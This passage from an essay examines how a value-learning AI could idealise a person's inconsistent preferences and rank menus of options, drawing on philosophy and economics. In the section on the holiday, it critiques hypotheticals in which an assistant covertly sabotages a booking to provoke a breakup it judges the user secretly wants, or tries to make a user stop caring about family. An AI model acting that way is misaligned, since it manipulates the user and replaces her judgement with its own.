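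The idea of structural rationality makes Hausman's reply more precise. It concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she came to have them. Suppose the woman intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes the choice is up to her. Structural rationality then requires her to intend to choose the fruit. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes met every requirement of this kind but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual attitudes. She could come to have these preferences by reasoning, because a friend pointed out the mismatch, or by luck.

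This seems to me a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, since it describes a standard and not a mechanism in anyone's head. But a value-learning system also needs the standard to pick out one ranking. Tom's circular preferences among apples, oranges and pears show that it may not. He becomes consistent if he reverses any one of his three preferences:

| Preference that Tom reverses | His new ranking |
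|---|---|
| Pear over apple | apple ≻ orange ≻ pear |
| Apple over orange | orange ≻ pear ≻ apple |
| Orange over pear | pear ≻ apple ≻ orange |

Each repair changes exactly one preference, and each fruit comes top in one of the repairs. If Tom felt less strongly about one pair than about the others, the system could reverse his preference for that pair. This is sensible for fruit but riskier where temptation is involved, because a person's strongest desire may be the one they most want to be rid of.

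The same problem arises for the woman with the cake. She could become consistent by intending to choose the fruit or by no longer intending to stay healthy. Defenders of the structural account can reply that giving up on her health would create new conflicts, for example with her reasons for going running. That is plausible for someone who has built much of her life around being healthy, but other people may be able to drop an intention with fewer conflicts.

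Another way to break the tie is to treat a person's preferences as evidence about what is good for her. On this view, they are good evidence when they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. If two repairs of her preferences are equally close, an assistant can choose between them using a widely accepted claim about welfare, such as that health is usually good for you. This favours the fruit over the cake, but it doesn't help with Tom's apples and pears. It also changes the target, because the assistant now aims partly at what is good for the woman and not only at what she would choose.

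A consistency test also can't correct preferences that are already consistent. Alan asked for $3.55 to listen to an unpleasant noise because an arbitrary number had influenced him, but his prices were consistent with one another. On the structural account, his purified price is therefore still $3.55, and Betty's is still $5.76.

### Adding information

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would not be helping him. Fred's reasoning is sound and his preferences are consistent, but he lacks a fact, and we can say what he would choose if he had it.

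Designers of AI systems face less tidy versions of this problem. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a person who smokes only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should help him to smoke or act on what he would want if he knew the truth. Full-information accounts in philosophy favour the second option. They have some everyday support because, as *On the limits of idealized values* points out, people who are unsure what matters to them ask what they would think if they understood the situation better or were less upset.

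It is harder to say how much information the imagined person should have. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at the current versions, each of which fixes a problem with the one before:

1. What is good for a person is what she desires. But she may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to her in the long term.
2. It is what she would desire if she had all the information about it. But she may not be able to understand the information, and a description of a film does not tell her what effect watching it would have on her.
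3. It is what she would desire if she understood everything, reasoned well and had experienced every life open to her. But the person who had done all this might have little in common with her.
4. It is what this fully informed self would want her actual self to want.

Shemmer illustrates the problem with the third version by imagining an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the afternoon on a theorem is a poor guide to what would be good for the labourer. The fourth version, from the philosopher Peter Railton, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser, who can want theorems for himself and something else for the labourer. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser account.

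### Objections to the ideal adviser

An adviser has to decide which of his own wants to pass on. Shemmer gives the example of an adviser who has tasted many good wines and now likes expensive ones. He knows that his actual self has a less refined palate and wouldn't enjoy them enough to justify the price, so he advises against them. This is good advice, but it relies on an idea of what would be worthwhile for the actual self, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Without that idea the advice could be awful, since an adviser might want leisure for himself and a life of toil for his less informed counterpart. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for the other person, so the definition is circular. A designer has to remove this circularity, because the system needs a specification of what the adviser is trying to achieve before it can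 predict the advice.

Another objection, from the philosopher Connie Rosati, is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and an adviser may care about different things. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) takes the case of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. But if the woman has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

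Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be can count among her motivations. If the woman would like to be kinder, advice from a kinder self connects with something she cares about. This seems right, though it doesn't help with someone who is content to be blunt. Norlin suggests limiting the adviser to what the actual person is capable of knowing. This would keep the adviser closer to the actual person, but how close depends on how long the person has to learn, since the labourer may well be capable of learning mathematics if he has ten years.

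Another objection is that the answer may depend on the order in which the adviser learns things. Shemmer imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. If he had read the sceptics before the scriptures, he might have learned the same facts without converting. The two fully informed selves would probably give the actual person different advice about how to spend Sundays. The order doesn't matter for simple facts, since Fred would pick box B in whatever order he learned about the boxes. It matters more for experiences, because living one kind of life can change how a person responds to the next.

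One proposed repair is for the adviser to forget each life before trying another, so that earlier lives don't affect how it experiences later ones, but someone still has to compare the lives at the end. Rosati doubts that anyone could fairly compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity, because fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no stable personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks that Rosati has found serious difficulties but hasn't proved that such an adviser is impossible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, goes further than Rosati and argues that the whole approach is unworkable.

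### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for AI allows for answers that vary. A superintelligent system acting for humanity as a whole would aim at our "extrapolated volition", which is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up together for longer. This volition is "coherent" where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Almost everyone would presumably want the system not to destroy humanity, for example, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the system should leave that choice to them.

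The parts about knowledge, thinking and self-improvement also apply to one person. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up the justification that he is protecting other people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A system with this information would predict that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Partly because Fred wants to become that kind of person, the system would conclude that killing Steve is not part of his volition.

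Yudkowsky suggests measuring three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. A person may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know today.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. She may not want the banana if she gets it, and complain if she doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She might agree at once, or only after years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

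As these grow, the system should become less willing to act, especially when it would be making something happen and not just preventing it. Suppose that a person's very distant future self has an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons that mean nothing to her today. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill her life with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes. (He called the three measures ad hoc, and before he finished the essay he had demoted some of the rules about how strongly to act from the core of the proposal.)

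This is the best reply I know to the problem of order. If learning the facts in one order would make a person religious and learning them in another wouldn't, the system should treat the difference as spread and leave the decision to her. The reply works less well when the system has to act. An assistant that must buy Jane's dinner at 11:00 cannot wait to find out whether she will settle on pasta or chicken.

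Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, considers someone who has Tom's problem with three pizza toppings. The system could give her what she would pick from all three, give her what she would enjoy most, or let her choose her own toppings. It could also work out what she would ask for after someone explained circular preferences to her. If her answer varied wildly with the explanation, the system would fall back on one of the other options. I think most people would accept any of these from a helpful friend. But the topping she would pick and the one she would enjoy most may differ, and then someone has to decide which fallback comes first.

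The extrapolation is also supposed to follow people's own wishes about how it is done. Yudkowsky acknowledges that programmers must first write down a definition of volition, which a system can then use to find a better one. Different starting definitions might all lead to much the same result, or they might lead to different results that each count as correct by their own standards. According to Arbital, even phrases such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden, and nobody should use the proposal for their first attempt at a highly capable AI. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about aligning AI with people who are in conflict with themselves, calls the proposal promising but still far from something an engineer could implement.

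Some defenders reply to these objections that the extrapolation only needs to be fairly accurate, because it is a way to find out what is good for a person and not a definition of it. This is reasonable, but it makes idealised choice part of the evidence, and the designer still has to say what it is evidence of. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's paper, takes up a related objection. If a person's responses track some independent fact about what is good for her, it is easy to see why better-informed responses are more reliable. But most philosophers who idealise think that the responses themselves make something good for her, and then it is less obvious why her informed responses should have more authority than her current ones.

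### A smaller step

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how she errs, has proposed a more modest form of extrapolation that uses questions he calls "one-step hypotheticals". The system estimates what a person would think in response to a brief event that could happen to her, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television. For example, someone might ask her whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. She has probably never considered this, but she could form a view without first becoming wiser or better informed.

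Armstrong requires each event to be short, to fall within a limited period, such as a week, and to be the first of its kind in that period. These limits prevent the system from leading a person through a long series of questions until she agrees with something she would have rejected at the start. The system estimates her reactions rather than asking her every question, and its estimates should be as close as possible to her unprepared reactions.

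This makes the idealised self much more like the actual person, and it removes most of the problem of order because nothing comes before the question, but it doesn't produce a single answer. Armstrong expects different wordings to prompt different ways of thinking and so produce contradictions, perhaps more than everyday questions do. When someone asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent new ones, he said they would do a bit of both. Alan might name a high price for the noise if the question mentioned a high number, and a low price if it mentioned a low one. The system would learn how easily his price moves, which is useful, but it would still need a way to combine the answers.

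Small steps also miss things. A week of unprepared reactions might never show that Fred's concern for other people is really hatred of Steve. Longer reflection might show it, but would also give the system more chances to make mistakes.

### The holiday

*The self-unalignment problem* gives an example of how badly this could go. A woman asks her AI assistant to find a nice destination for a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, that she could overcome this fear by staying at her friend Pete's place, and that she secretly knows she would prefer someone less selfish. It decides that she actually wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to try to start a fight.

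The assistant might be wrong about her, in which case the fault lies in its prediction. But the booking still seems like a betrayal even if the assistant is right that she would leave him after years of reflection. She has several conflicting wishes, and her current way of weighing them keeps her in the relationship. The assistant has learned her wishes but replaced her way of weighing them with its own.

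Following requests literally is not safe either. In another example from the same essay, someone asks an assistant to help her be more productive at work. She would get more done, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about her friends, her family, sport and art, so the assistant tries to make her stop, even though it may understand that this is not what she really wants.

Yudkowsky has a rule that would have stopped the holiday booking. Someone who wants to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. The woman would hardly agree to a horrible hotel. But Yudkowsky means the rule for people, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He doesn't think a machine with a genie's powers would be helping Fred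 if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted. So the rule would protect people least from very capable systems, which are also the ones that could simulate years of someone's thoughts. I find his view persuasive when the wish would kill Fred, but much less so for a woman whose relationship might merely be a mistake.

How the assistant influences a person's choice also matters. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. A year later, the woman could be glad that she had left and still be angry that her assistant had engineered it.

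### Which corrections count?

The manager of Joe's cafeteria has to decide whether Joe's response to the display is a mistake, and the woman's assistant has to decide whether her fear of living alone is a distortion or a good reason to stay. Both need a rule for what counts as a mistake, and they can't get one by watching Joe or the woman for longer.

Shemmer examines a strict rule that an adviser should recommend only what the actual person could have good reason to accept. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. The adviser can tell her not to, because she already wants to stay alive and could in principle check what is in the glass. Now suppose she has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the adviser cannot justify recommending vanilla, because it serves no goal she already has. The adviser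 could say that the person wants pleasure, but this would bring back the kind of notion the account was meant to explain. Shemmer concludes that the rule leaves out things we would ordinarily call good for her.

This may matter less for an assistant than for a theory of well-being, because the assistant can offer her a spoonful of vanilla and see what she thinks. The rule would also protect the woman on holiday, who could hardly accept the booking if someone explained it to her. But the rule takes a person's existing goals as given. When those goals conflict, as they do for the woman who wants both cake and good health, a correction that serves one may get in the way of another.

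The person's own meta-preferences could supply the rule instead. Franklin and colleagues argue that the usual conditions for idealised choice, such as calm reflection, full information and plenty of time, are already meta-preferences. Some people would reject these conditions because they feel their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives. A system could therefore ask each person which version of themselves to trust.

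She may not have a single answer to that either. The man who wants to stop reading the news in bed might say at lunchtime that his calm, rested self should decide. At midnight he might say that his lunchtime answer is only what he thinks he ought to say. Each version of him trusts itself, so whichever one a system started from would confirm that choice. *The self-unalignment problem* predicts that this is common, and that each person has many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, possibly infinitely many. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone also has to weigh the two levels against each other.

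A designer could have the system keep every ranking that survives the corrections she is willing to defend, rather than try to narrow them to one. For Tom, the system would keep all three rankings and look for a fruit bowl that does reasonably well whichever one he turns out to have.

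## What if the system considered every preference the person might have?

Tom's three repaired rankings are potential preferences, complete and consistent rankings that he might have, whether or not he has them now. If a system judges its offers to him against all three, they form its admissible set, the rankings it takes into account.

Considering every preference is easiest when the system chooses a menu (a set of options) and Tom then picks from it. A bowl with all three fruits contains his favourite under every ranking. A bowl with any two contains his favourite under two of the rankings and his second choice under the third. Designers need a rule for comparing menus in general, and economists have proposed several.

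### Preferences a person might have had, or might come to have

Economists have traditionally judged social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Sugden's *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998) describes a rival view that judges them by the opportunities open to each person. Its proponents have to explain why options matter when nobody takes them. If a woman is certain to choose an apple, it is not obvious what she gains from also being offered a pear.

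One answer is that she might reasonably have wanted the pear. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, traces this approach to Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*. Sugden, in *Measuring Opportunity*, argues for it on the grounds that people often lack stable or consistent preferences. He would therefore measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, instead of the preferences she actually has.

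Costella has an example that shows why current preferences can be a poor guide even when they are consistent. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob adapts until he prefers farming. Judged by the preferences he has now, he has lost nothing, because he can still do the job he likes best. Most political philosophers would say that he is less free than before. An observer who kept his earlier ranking in the admissible set could agree with them, but a system that began watching Bob after the ban would have no record of that ranking. (Costella herself thinks that potential preferences are an unnecessary detour. On her view, Bob's choice of job expresses what he cares about only if he had a different job to turn down, and his actual preferences can show whether he did.)

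Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, reached a similar idea by studying choices between menus. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, but he allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either one alone. Jane, who wanted pasta at 10:00 and chicken at 10:30, shows how this can happen. Suppose the dish she wants this evening will be worth 10 to her and the other will be worth 6, and she is equally likely to want either. If her assistant buys ingredients for one dish, dinner is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8 on average. If it buys both, dinner is worth 10, because she can choose this evening. If she already knew that she would want pasta, the chicken would add nothing.

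Kreps proved that an observer can describe choices of this kind as if the person were uncertain about her future tastes. The theorem is about her choices and does not show that she has a list of possible tastes in mind.

The preferences someone might come to have also differ from those it would be reasonable for her to have. Bob may be certain that he will never want to be a doctor again. Uncertainty about his future tastes then gives him no reason to care about the medical schools, even if it would still be reasonable for him to want to be a doctor.

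### Three rules for ranking menus

The simplest rule is to count the options. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed it in 1990 as a measure of freedom. As Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, explains, they derived it from three assumptions:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
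- If someone adds the same new option to two menus, or removes an option that they share, this does not change how the menus compare.

Counting is the only rule that satisfies all three assumptions. An apple alone and an orange alone offer equal freedom, so adding a pear to each makes {apple, pear} equal to {orange, pear}. A pear alone also equals a plum alone, so adding an orange to each makes {orange, pear} equal to {orange, plum}. Therefore {apple, pear} equals {orange, plum}. Similar steps show that any two menus of the same size are equal, and the second assumption makes larger menus better.

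The main problem is the assumption about menus with one option, which makes being offered only a wonderful job equal to being offered only a dismal one. Foster shows that weakening the other two assumptions does not help much. A designer can then stop counting options at some number, or treat all menus as equal, but still cannot take account of how good the options are. Counting might suit someone who knows nothing about the options' quality, but an assistant that has worked for its principal for years knows more than that.

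Foster's own rule, effective freedom, uses the admissible set. Menu A is at least as good as menu B if every admissible ranking finds something in A that is at least as good as anything in B. Writing Π for the admissible set:

A ≽* B if and only if, for every ranking R in Π, there is some a in A such that a R b for all b in B

The option a can be different for each ranking. A is strictly better than B if, in addition, at least one ranking puts something in A above everything in B. When some rankings favour A and others favour B, the rule does not compare them.

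Effective freedom can compare menus even when a person's rankings disagree about every pair of options. Foster imagines a film fan, Kamala, who on some nights wants as many dance scenes and as few fights as possible, and on other nights wants the reverse. Her two rankings of four films are exact opposites. But a menu of the two films at the ends of the rankings is better than a menu of the two in the middle, because it contains her favourite film on either kind of night.

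The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted a rule that could compare any two menus. He gave each ranking j a utility function u_j and a probability p_j that it will be the person's ranking when she chooses. A menu's value is then

V(A) = Σ p_j max u_j(a), with the maximum taken over the options a in A

The formula finds the best option in the menu under each ranking, then averages the values of those best options, weighting each by the ranking's probability. The calculation for Jane's dinner used this formula. Nehring (1999) gives conditions under which a person's own choices between menus would follow it.

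### An evening out

Suppose an assistant is arranging its principal's Friday evening. It can hold tickets for her until she gets home and decides what she wants to do. The options are a loud concert (x), a film (y) and a quiet dinner (z), and the assistant thinks she will have one of two rankings:

| | Concert (x) | Film (y) | Dinner (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ranking 2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

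The assistant can hold either the concert and the dinner, {x, z}, or the film alone, {y}. With {x, z} she gets an evening worth 10 under either ranking, because she goes to the concert if she has ranking 1 and to dinner if she has ranking 2. With {y} she gets 7 under either ranking. So {x, z} is better according to both effective freedom and Arrow's rule, whatever the probabilities are.

Now suppose the assistant has to buy one ticket before she gets home. If the rankings are equally likely, the concert and the dinner are each worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average, and the film is worth 7. The film is therefore the best single purchase, even though neither ranking puts it first and {y} was the worse menu. Keeping both the concert and the dinner available was valuable only because she could choose after finding out what she wanted.

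The economist Amartya Sen proposed a stricter rule for decisions that people have to make before they know their preference. Under this rule, A is at least as good as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every ranking. The rule gives no answer here, because the film ranks above the concert in one ranking and below it in the other, and the same is true of the film and the dinner. It does not even rank {x, z} as at least as good as itself. Sen also discusses choosing the option with the best worst case, which would again favour the film because it is never worth less than 7.

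Then the assistant notices that its principal saved a review of the film months ago. It admits a third ranking, on which the film is worth 10 and the concert and dinner are worth nothing. The comparison between the two menus changes:

| Rule | Rankings 1 and 2 | Rankings 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | {x, z} is better, 2 to 1 | {x, z} is better, 2 to 1 |
| Effective freedom | {x, z} is better | No comparison |
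| Arrow's rule with equal probabilities | {x, z} is better, 10 to 7 | {y} is better, 8 to 6.67 |

Under ranking 3, {x, z} contains nothing she wants, so its average falls to (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.67. The average for {y} rises to (7 + 7 + 10)/3 = 8. Effective freedom can no longer compare the menus because {x, z} is better under rankings 1 and 2 but {y} is better under ranking 3.

### From one ranking to all of them

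Foster points out that effective freedom reduces to familiar rules when the admissible set is as small or as large as possible. If the set contains only one ranking, effective freedom becomes ordinary preference satisfaction, so a menu is exactly as good as its best option. For example, if the principal certainly has ranking 1, having the dinner on the menu as well as the concert adds no value.

If the system considers every logically possible ranking, effective freedom reduces to set inclusion. Option set A is at least as good as option set B only if A contains everything in B, because for any option that A lacks, some ranking puts that option first. The assistant could conclude that a choice among all three tickets is better than a choice between two of them. But it could not conclude that a choice among a hundred excellent evenings is better than one dreadful evening, unless the dreadful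 one was also on the list.

Far fewer rankings can produce this result. Effective freedom reduces to set inclusion when each option is the sole top choice in at least one admissible ranking. Tom's three rankings meet this condition, and so do the three for the evening out. One saved review therefore made effective freedom as uninformative in the evening-out example as it would have been if every conceivable preference were admitted. A designer who includes every preference to be cautious may learn only that a larger menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.

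Foster also fills the gaps by counting the options that a menu effectively offers. An option counts if, under every admissible ranking, the menu contains something at least as good, even if the option itself isn't on the menu. With rankings 1 and 2, {x, z} scores 3, because the concert or the dinner is always at least as good as the film, while {y} scores 1. With ranking 3 added, {x, z} scores 2 and {y} still scores 1. So Foster's count ranks the menu of concert and dinner higher, while Arrow's rule with equal probabilities ranks the film higher. Both agree with effective freedom whenever it can compare two menus, but they disagree here because Arrow's rule depends on how much better one option is than another.

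Treating all rankings as equally likely isn't neutral either, because it leads back to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. Suppose an assistant knows nothing about how its principal ranks three options, so it gives the six possible orders (leaving out ties) equal probability. It scores a first choice as 3, a second choice as 2 and a third choice as 1. By Arrow's rule, any single option is then worth 2 on average, any pair is worth 2.67, and the full set is worth 3. The value of a set therefore depends only on how many options it contains.

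### Which rankings should count?

The assistant switched from the concert and dinner to the film because it had admitted ranking 3; the tickets themselves hadn't changed. Under these rules, the choice depends mostly on which rankings the designer decides are admissible before anyone applies a formula.

Costella describes several proposed tests for which preferences to admit. Some rely on an objective account of what is reasonable. Others admit the preferences that the person could have in future, those of her social group, or those that a large enough share of society holds. Pattanaik and Xu (1998) used the preferences of a reasonable person in *On Preference and Freedom*. These tests can easily give different results for ranking 3. If 30 per cent of people in the principal's city would put the film first, a designer who required 20 per cent would admit the ranking, but one who required 40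 per cent would not. If the principal has disliked films all her life, a test based on her future preferences might exclude the ranking whatever others in the city think.

The philosopher Constanze Binder would instead start from the person's own deeper values. As Costella explains the method, it places one option above another only when none of the person's values ranks the first one lower. It then admits every complete and consistent ranking that respects those agreed comparisons. The advantage is that the method doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of a good evening. But suppose the principal values company, which gives her ranking 1, and peace and quiet, which gives her ranking 2. The two rankings disagree on every pair of options, so there are no agreed comparisons and every possible ranking is admissible.

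Some of the additional rankings make sense. If she gave her two values equal weight, the concert, film and dinner would be worth 5, 7 and 5, and she would put the film first. But the method also allows rankings that put the film last, which no weighting of her two values could produce with these numbers. The concert and the dinner would both have to be worth more than 7, which is impossible because their weighted values always add up to 10. Costella also points out that a person may not know how each of her values ranks the options, and that an observer would find this hard to work out.

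In *Freedom and Opportunity* (1999), Martin van Hees and Marcel Wissenburg argue that fixed preferences, possible future preferences and the preferences of reasonable people all leave important conceptual problems unsolved. They think rival measures of freedom differ because they contain different moral standards for the quality of options, not because they rest on different ideas of freedom. The example of the evening out supports this view, since two designers could both use effective freedom and still recommend different tickets because they disagree about what the principal could sensibly want.

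An admissible set based on a person's past can also be too narrow. If all the rankings the assistant considers for the woman who has eaten only chocolate ice cream put chocolate first, neither effective freedom nor Arrow's rule gives it any reason to offer vanilla as well, and she may never find out that she likes it. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues that freedom is valuable partly because it lets people improve their preferences by learning. To allow for this, the assistant would have to admit rankings for which it has no evidence yet, and every ranking it adds makes it harder to compare menus by effective freedom.

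### Scales and probabilities

Arrow's rule avoids gaps, but it requires information that a list of rankings doesn't contain: a probability for each ranking and a common scale for comparing an option's value across rankings.

Ranking 3 shows only that the film comes first and the other two options tie. Giving the film a value of 10 adds the claim that she would gain as much from the film under ranking 3 as from the concert under ranking 1. If the right value is 5, the average for {y} falls to (7 + 7 + 5)/3 = 6.33, and {x, z} is better again with 6.67. {y} has the higher average only if the film's value under ranking 3 is above 6. Her choices between evenings would not reveal this value, because under ranking 3 she would make the same choices whether the film was worth 5 or 10. Doubling all the rewards in a reward function is harmless when a system uses only that function, but it gives the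 function more influence when the system averages over several.

The probabilities matter just as much. Suppose the value is 10 again, ranking 3 has probability p, and rankings 1 and 2 share the rest equally. Then {x, z} is worth 10(1 − p) and {y} is worth 7(1 − p) + 10p. The two are equal when p = 3/13, or about 23 per cent, and the film is better when p is higher.

The assistant may not need an exact probability, though. Foster suggests checking whether a comparison holds across a range of probabilities. If the assistant is confident that p is below 15 per cent, it should hold the concert and dinner, whatever the exact figure is. If a designer requires the comparison to hold for every possible set of probabilities, Arrow's rule becomes effective freedom, which also removes the need for a common scale. If the comparison only has to hold across a narrower range, a rough idea of the probabilities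 may be enough, but a common scale is still needed.

A system could try to learn the missing numbers from how its principal chooses between menus. Jane's assistant might find that having both dishes available is worth 2 more to her than having only pasta. This would fit a 50 per cent chance that she will want chicken and a gain of 4 if she does, but it would fit a 10 per cent chance and a gain of 20 equally well. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing models of such choices cannot separate tastes from beliefs. This may not matter for ranking Jane's menus today, since only the product of the two numbers affects the result. It matters once the assistant learns something new about how likely she is to want chicken, because it then has to change the probability and keep the gain.

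Sadowski's solution is to observe how menu choices change with information. In a later model of this kind, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), information changes how likely each taste is but not the taste itself. A forecast of cold weather might make Jane more likely to want pasta without changing how much she would enjoy it. The assumption is reasonable for weather, but a designer would have to defend it in each case, since some news also changes the tastes themselves.

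Menu choices may not identify the admissible set either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, got uniqueness results that were not possible in Kreps's model, but only by considering a richer set of choices. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, such as a man who pays for an app that locks his phone at night. None of the three rules can explain his purchase, because they never treat a larger menu as worse. All these methods also need the person's choices between menus to be consistent, and someone whose choices between fruits form a cycle may also choose between fruit bowls in a cycle.

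### Choosing for someone

Sometimes the assistant has to pick one option, and a ranking of menus is seldom enough to determine which. A single option is a menu of one, so effective freedom ranks it above another option only if it is at least as good in every admissible ranking and strictly better in at least one.

The rankings do sometimes agree. Suppose Alan's admissible set contains every price for the noise from his own $3.55 to Betty's $5.76. If someone offers him $6 to listen, his assistant can accept, because he would gain under every ranking. If the offer is $3, it can refuse. If the offer is $4.50, the rankings disagree, and effective freedom favours passing the offer on to Alan, since being able to accept or refuse is better than being committed to either. If the assistant cannot reach him, effective freedom doesn't help it choose between accepting and refusing.

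Tom's case is worse because his three rankings do not all agree about any pair of fruits. Arrow's rule does not favor any fruit either if the assistant treats the rankings as equally likely and scores first, second and third choices as 2, 1 and 0, because each fruit then averages 1. In the evening-out example, the assistant could choose the film only because it had numbers for how much its principal would enjoy each option and how likely each ranking was.

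Potential preferences also rely on the person having some complete ranking by the time she chooses. Sugden had no such ranking when he stood thirsty in front of a cabinet of sweet drinks, but he still valued being able to buy a drink. His own work moved away from measures of this kind. The subtitle of *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (Sugden 2003) refers to "the impossibility of measuring" opportunity. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010), Sugden argues that measures based on a menu's contents miss the open-ended side of opportunity, which includes things nobody has thought to list.

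## Is it enough to give the person more to choose from?

Sugden doubts that anyone can measure opportunity, but by his opportunity criterion, having more to choose from is in a person's interest whether or not her preferences are coherent. One menu offers her more than another if it contains everything in the other menu and also something she might want to choose. The criterion is attractive for an assistant whose principal has no settled ranking to discover, because nobody has to work out which option she really prefers.

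### A settled wish to act on unsettled preferences

Sugden's case for the criterion depends on whom an economist is advising. Many welfare economists write as if advising a planner who wants to know what would be best for society. Sugden is a contractarian, which here means that he addresses citizens individually and looks for arrangements that each could value from their own point of view. He could appeal to their considered preferences (those that are coherent and survive experience and reflection) if he were sure that people had them, but his purchase of a sweet drink on a hot day suggests that people often lack such preferences.

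But he does have a considered view about being free to buy the drink. On reflection, he values being able to satisfy his desires as he experiences them, however arbitrary and unstable they are. This judgement stays the same even when his desires change with the height of the shelf.

A critic might object that merely wanting something is no reason to get it, and that satisfying a preference can't matter to someone who has no reason for having it. Sugden replies that a contractarian needs to check only that people could plausibly value this freedom and that it can be described without contradiction. He admits that not everyone will share his view, but he thinks it explains why economists have praised markets for giving customers what they want. His evidence that the view is common is fairly thin, mostly his own reaction and this tradition in economics.

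Sugden's later analogy in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* makes the view easier to accept. He imagines a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. She can't know whether at 80 she will want to take a world cruise, pay for care or leave her money to stray dogs. A financial adviser can still tell her that a larger pension is better, other things being equal, without judging any of these plans. Money is an easy case, though, because a larger pension lets her do everything a smaller one would. An assistant often has to give up one of the person's options to keep another.

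### Joe's lottery ticket

Sugden tests whether his view is coherent by applying it to a man who seems to need protecting from himself. The man is also called Joe, but he is not the cafeteria customer. He can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. In the next period, before the draw, he can sell the ticket back for £9.

Joe is equally likely to be happy or unhappy in each period, and he cannot predict his mood. When he is unhappy he likes risk, and would rather have the ticket than £11. When he is happy he is cautious, and would rather have £9 than the ticket. Neither attitude is unreasonable, since the ticket pays £10 on average. But if he buys the ticket for £11 when he is unhappy and sells it for £9 when he is happy, he loses £2.

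Sugden treats the two moods as two selves with different preferences, and starts the story when Joe is unhappy. The payoffs are in units of expected utility:

| Outcome | Unhappy Joe | Happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| He buys, then sells | −1 | −1 |
| He buys, then holds | 2 | −2 |

(The paper's prose lists the outcomes in one order and the payoffs in another, but its diagrams show which belong together.)

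Sugden then compares three decision trees. In T1, Joe can buy, and can sell if he has bought. T2 removes the option to sell, and T3 removes the option to buy.

In T1, unhappy Joe knows that if he buys, he is equally likely to become happy later and sell or to stay unhappy and hold. To him, buying is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, which is more than 0, so he buys. By happy Joe's standards, the same plan is worth (−1 − 2)/2 = −1.5. In T2, he buys and has to hold.

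| Tree | Value to unhappy Joe | Value to happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| T1: free to buy and sell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| T2: cannot sell | 2 | −2 |
| T3: cannot buy | 0 | 0 |

Joe doesn't like T1 best in either mood. When he is unhappy he likes T2 best, because it stops his happy self from selling, and when he is happy he likes T3 best, because it stops his unhappy self from buying.

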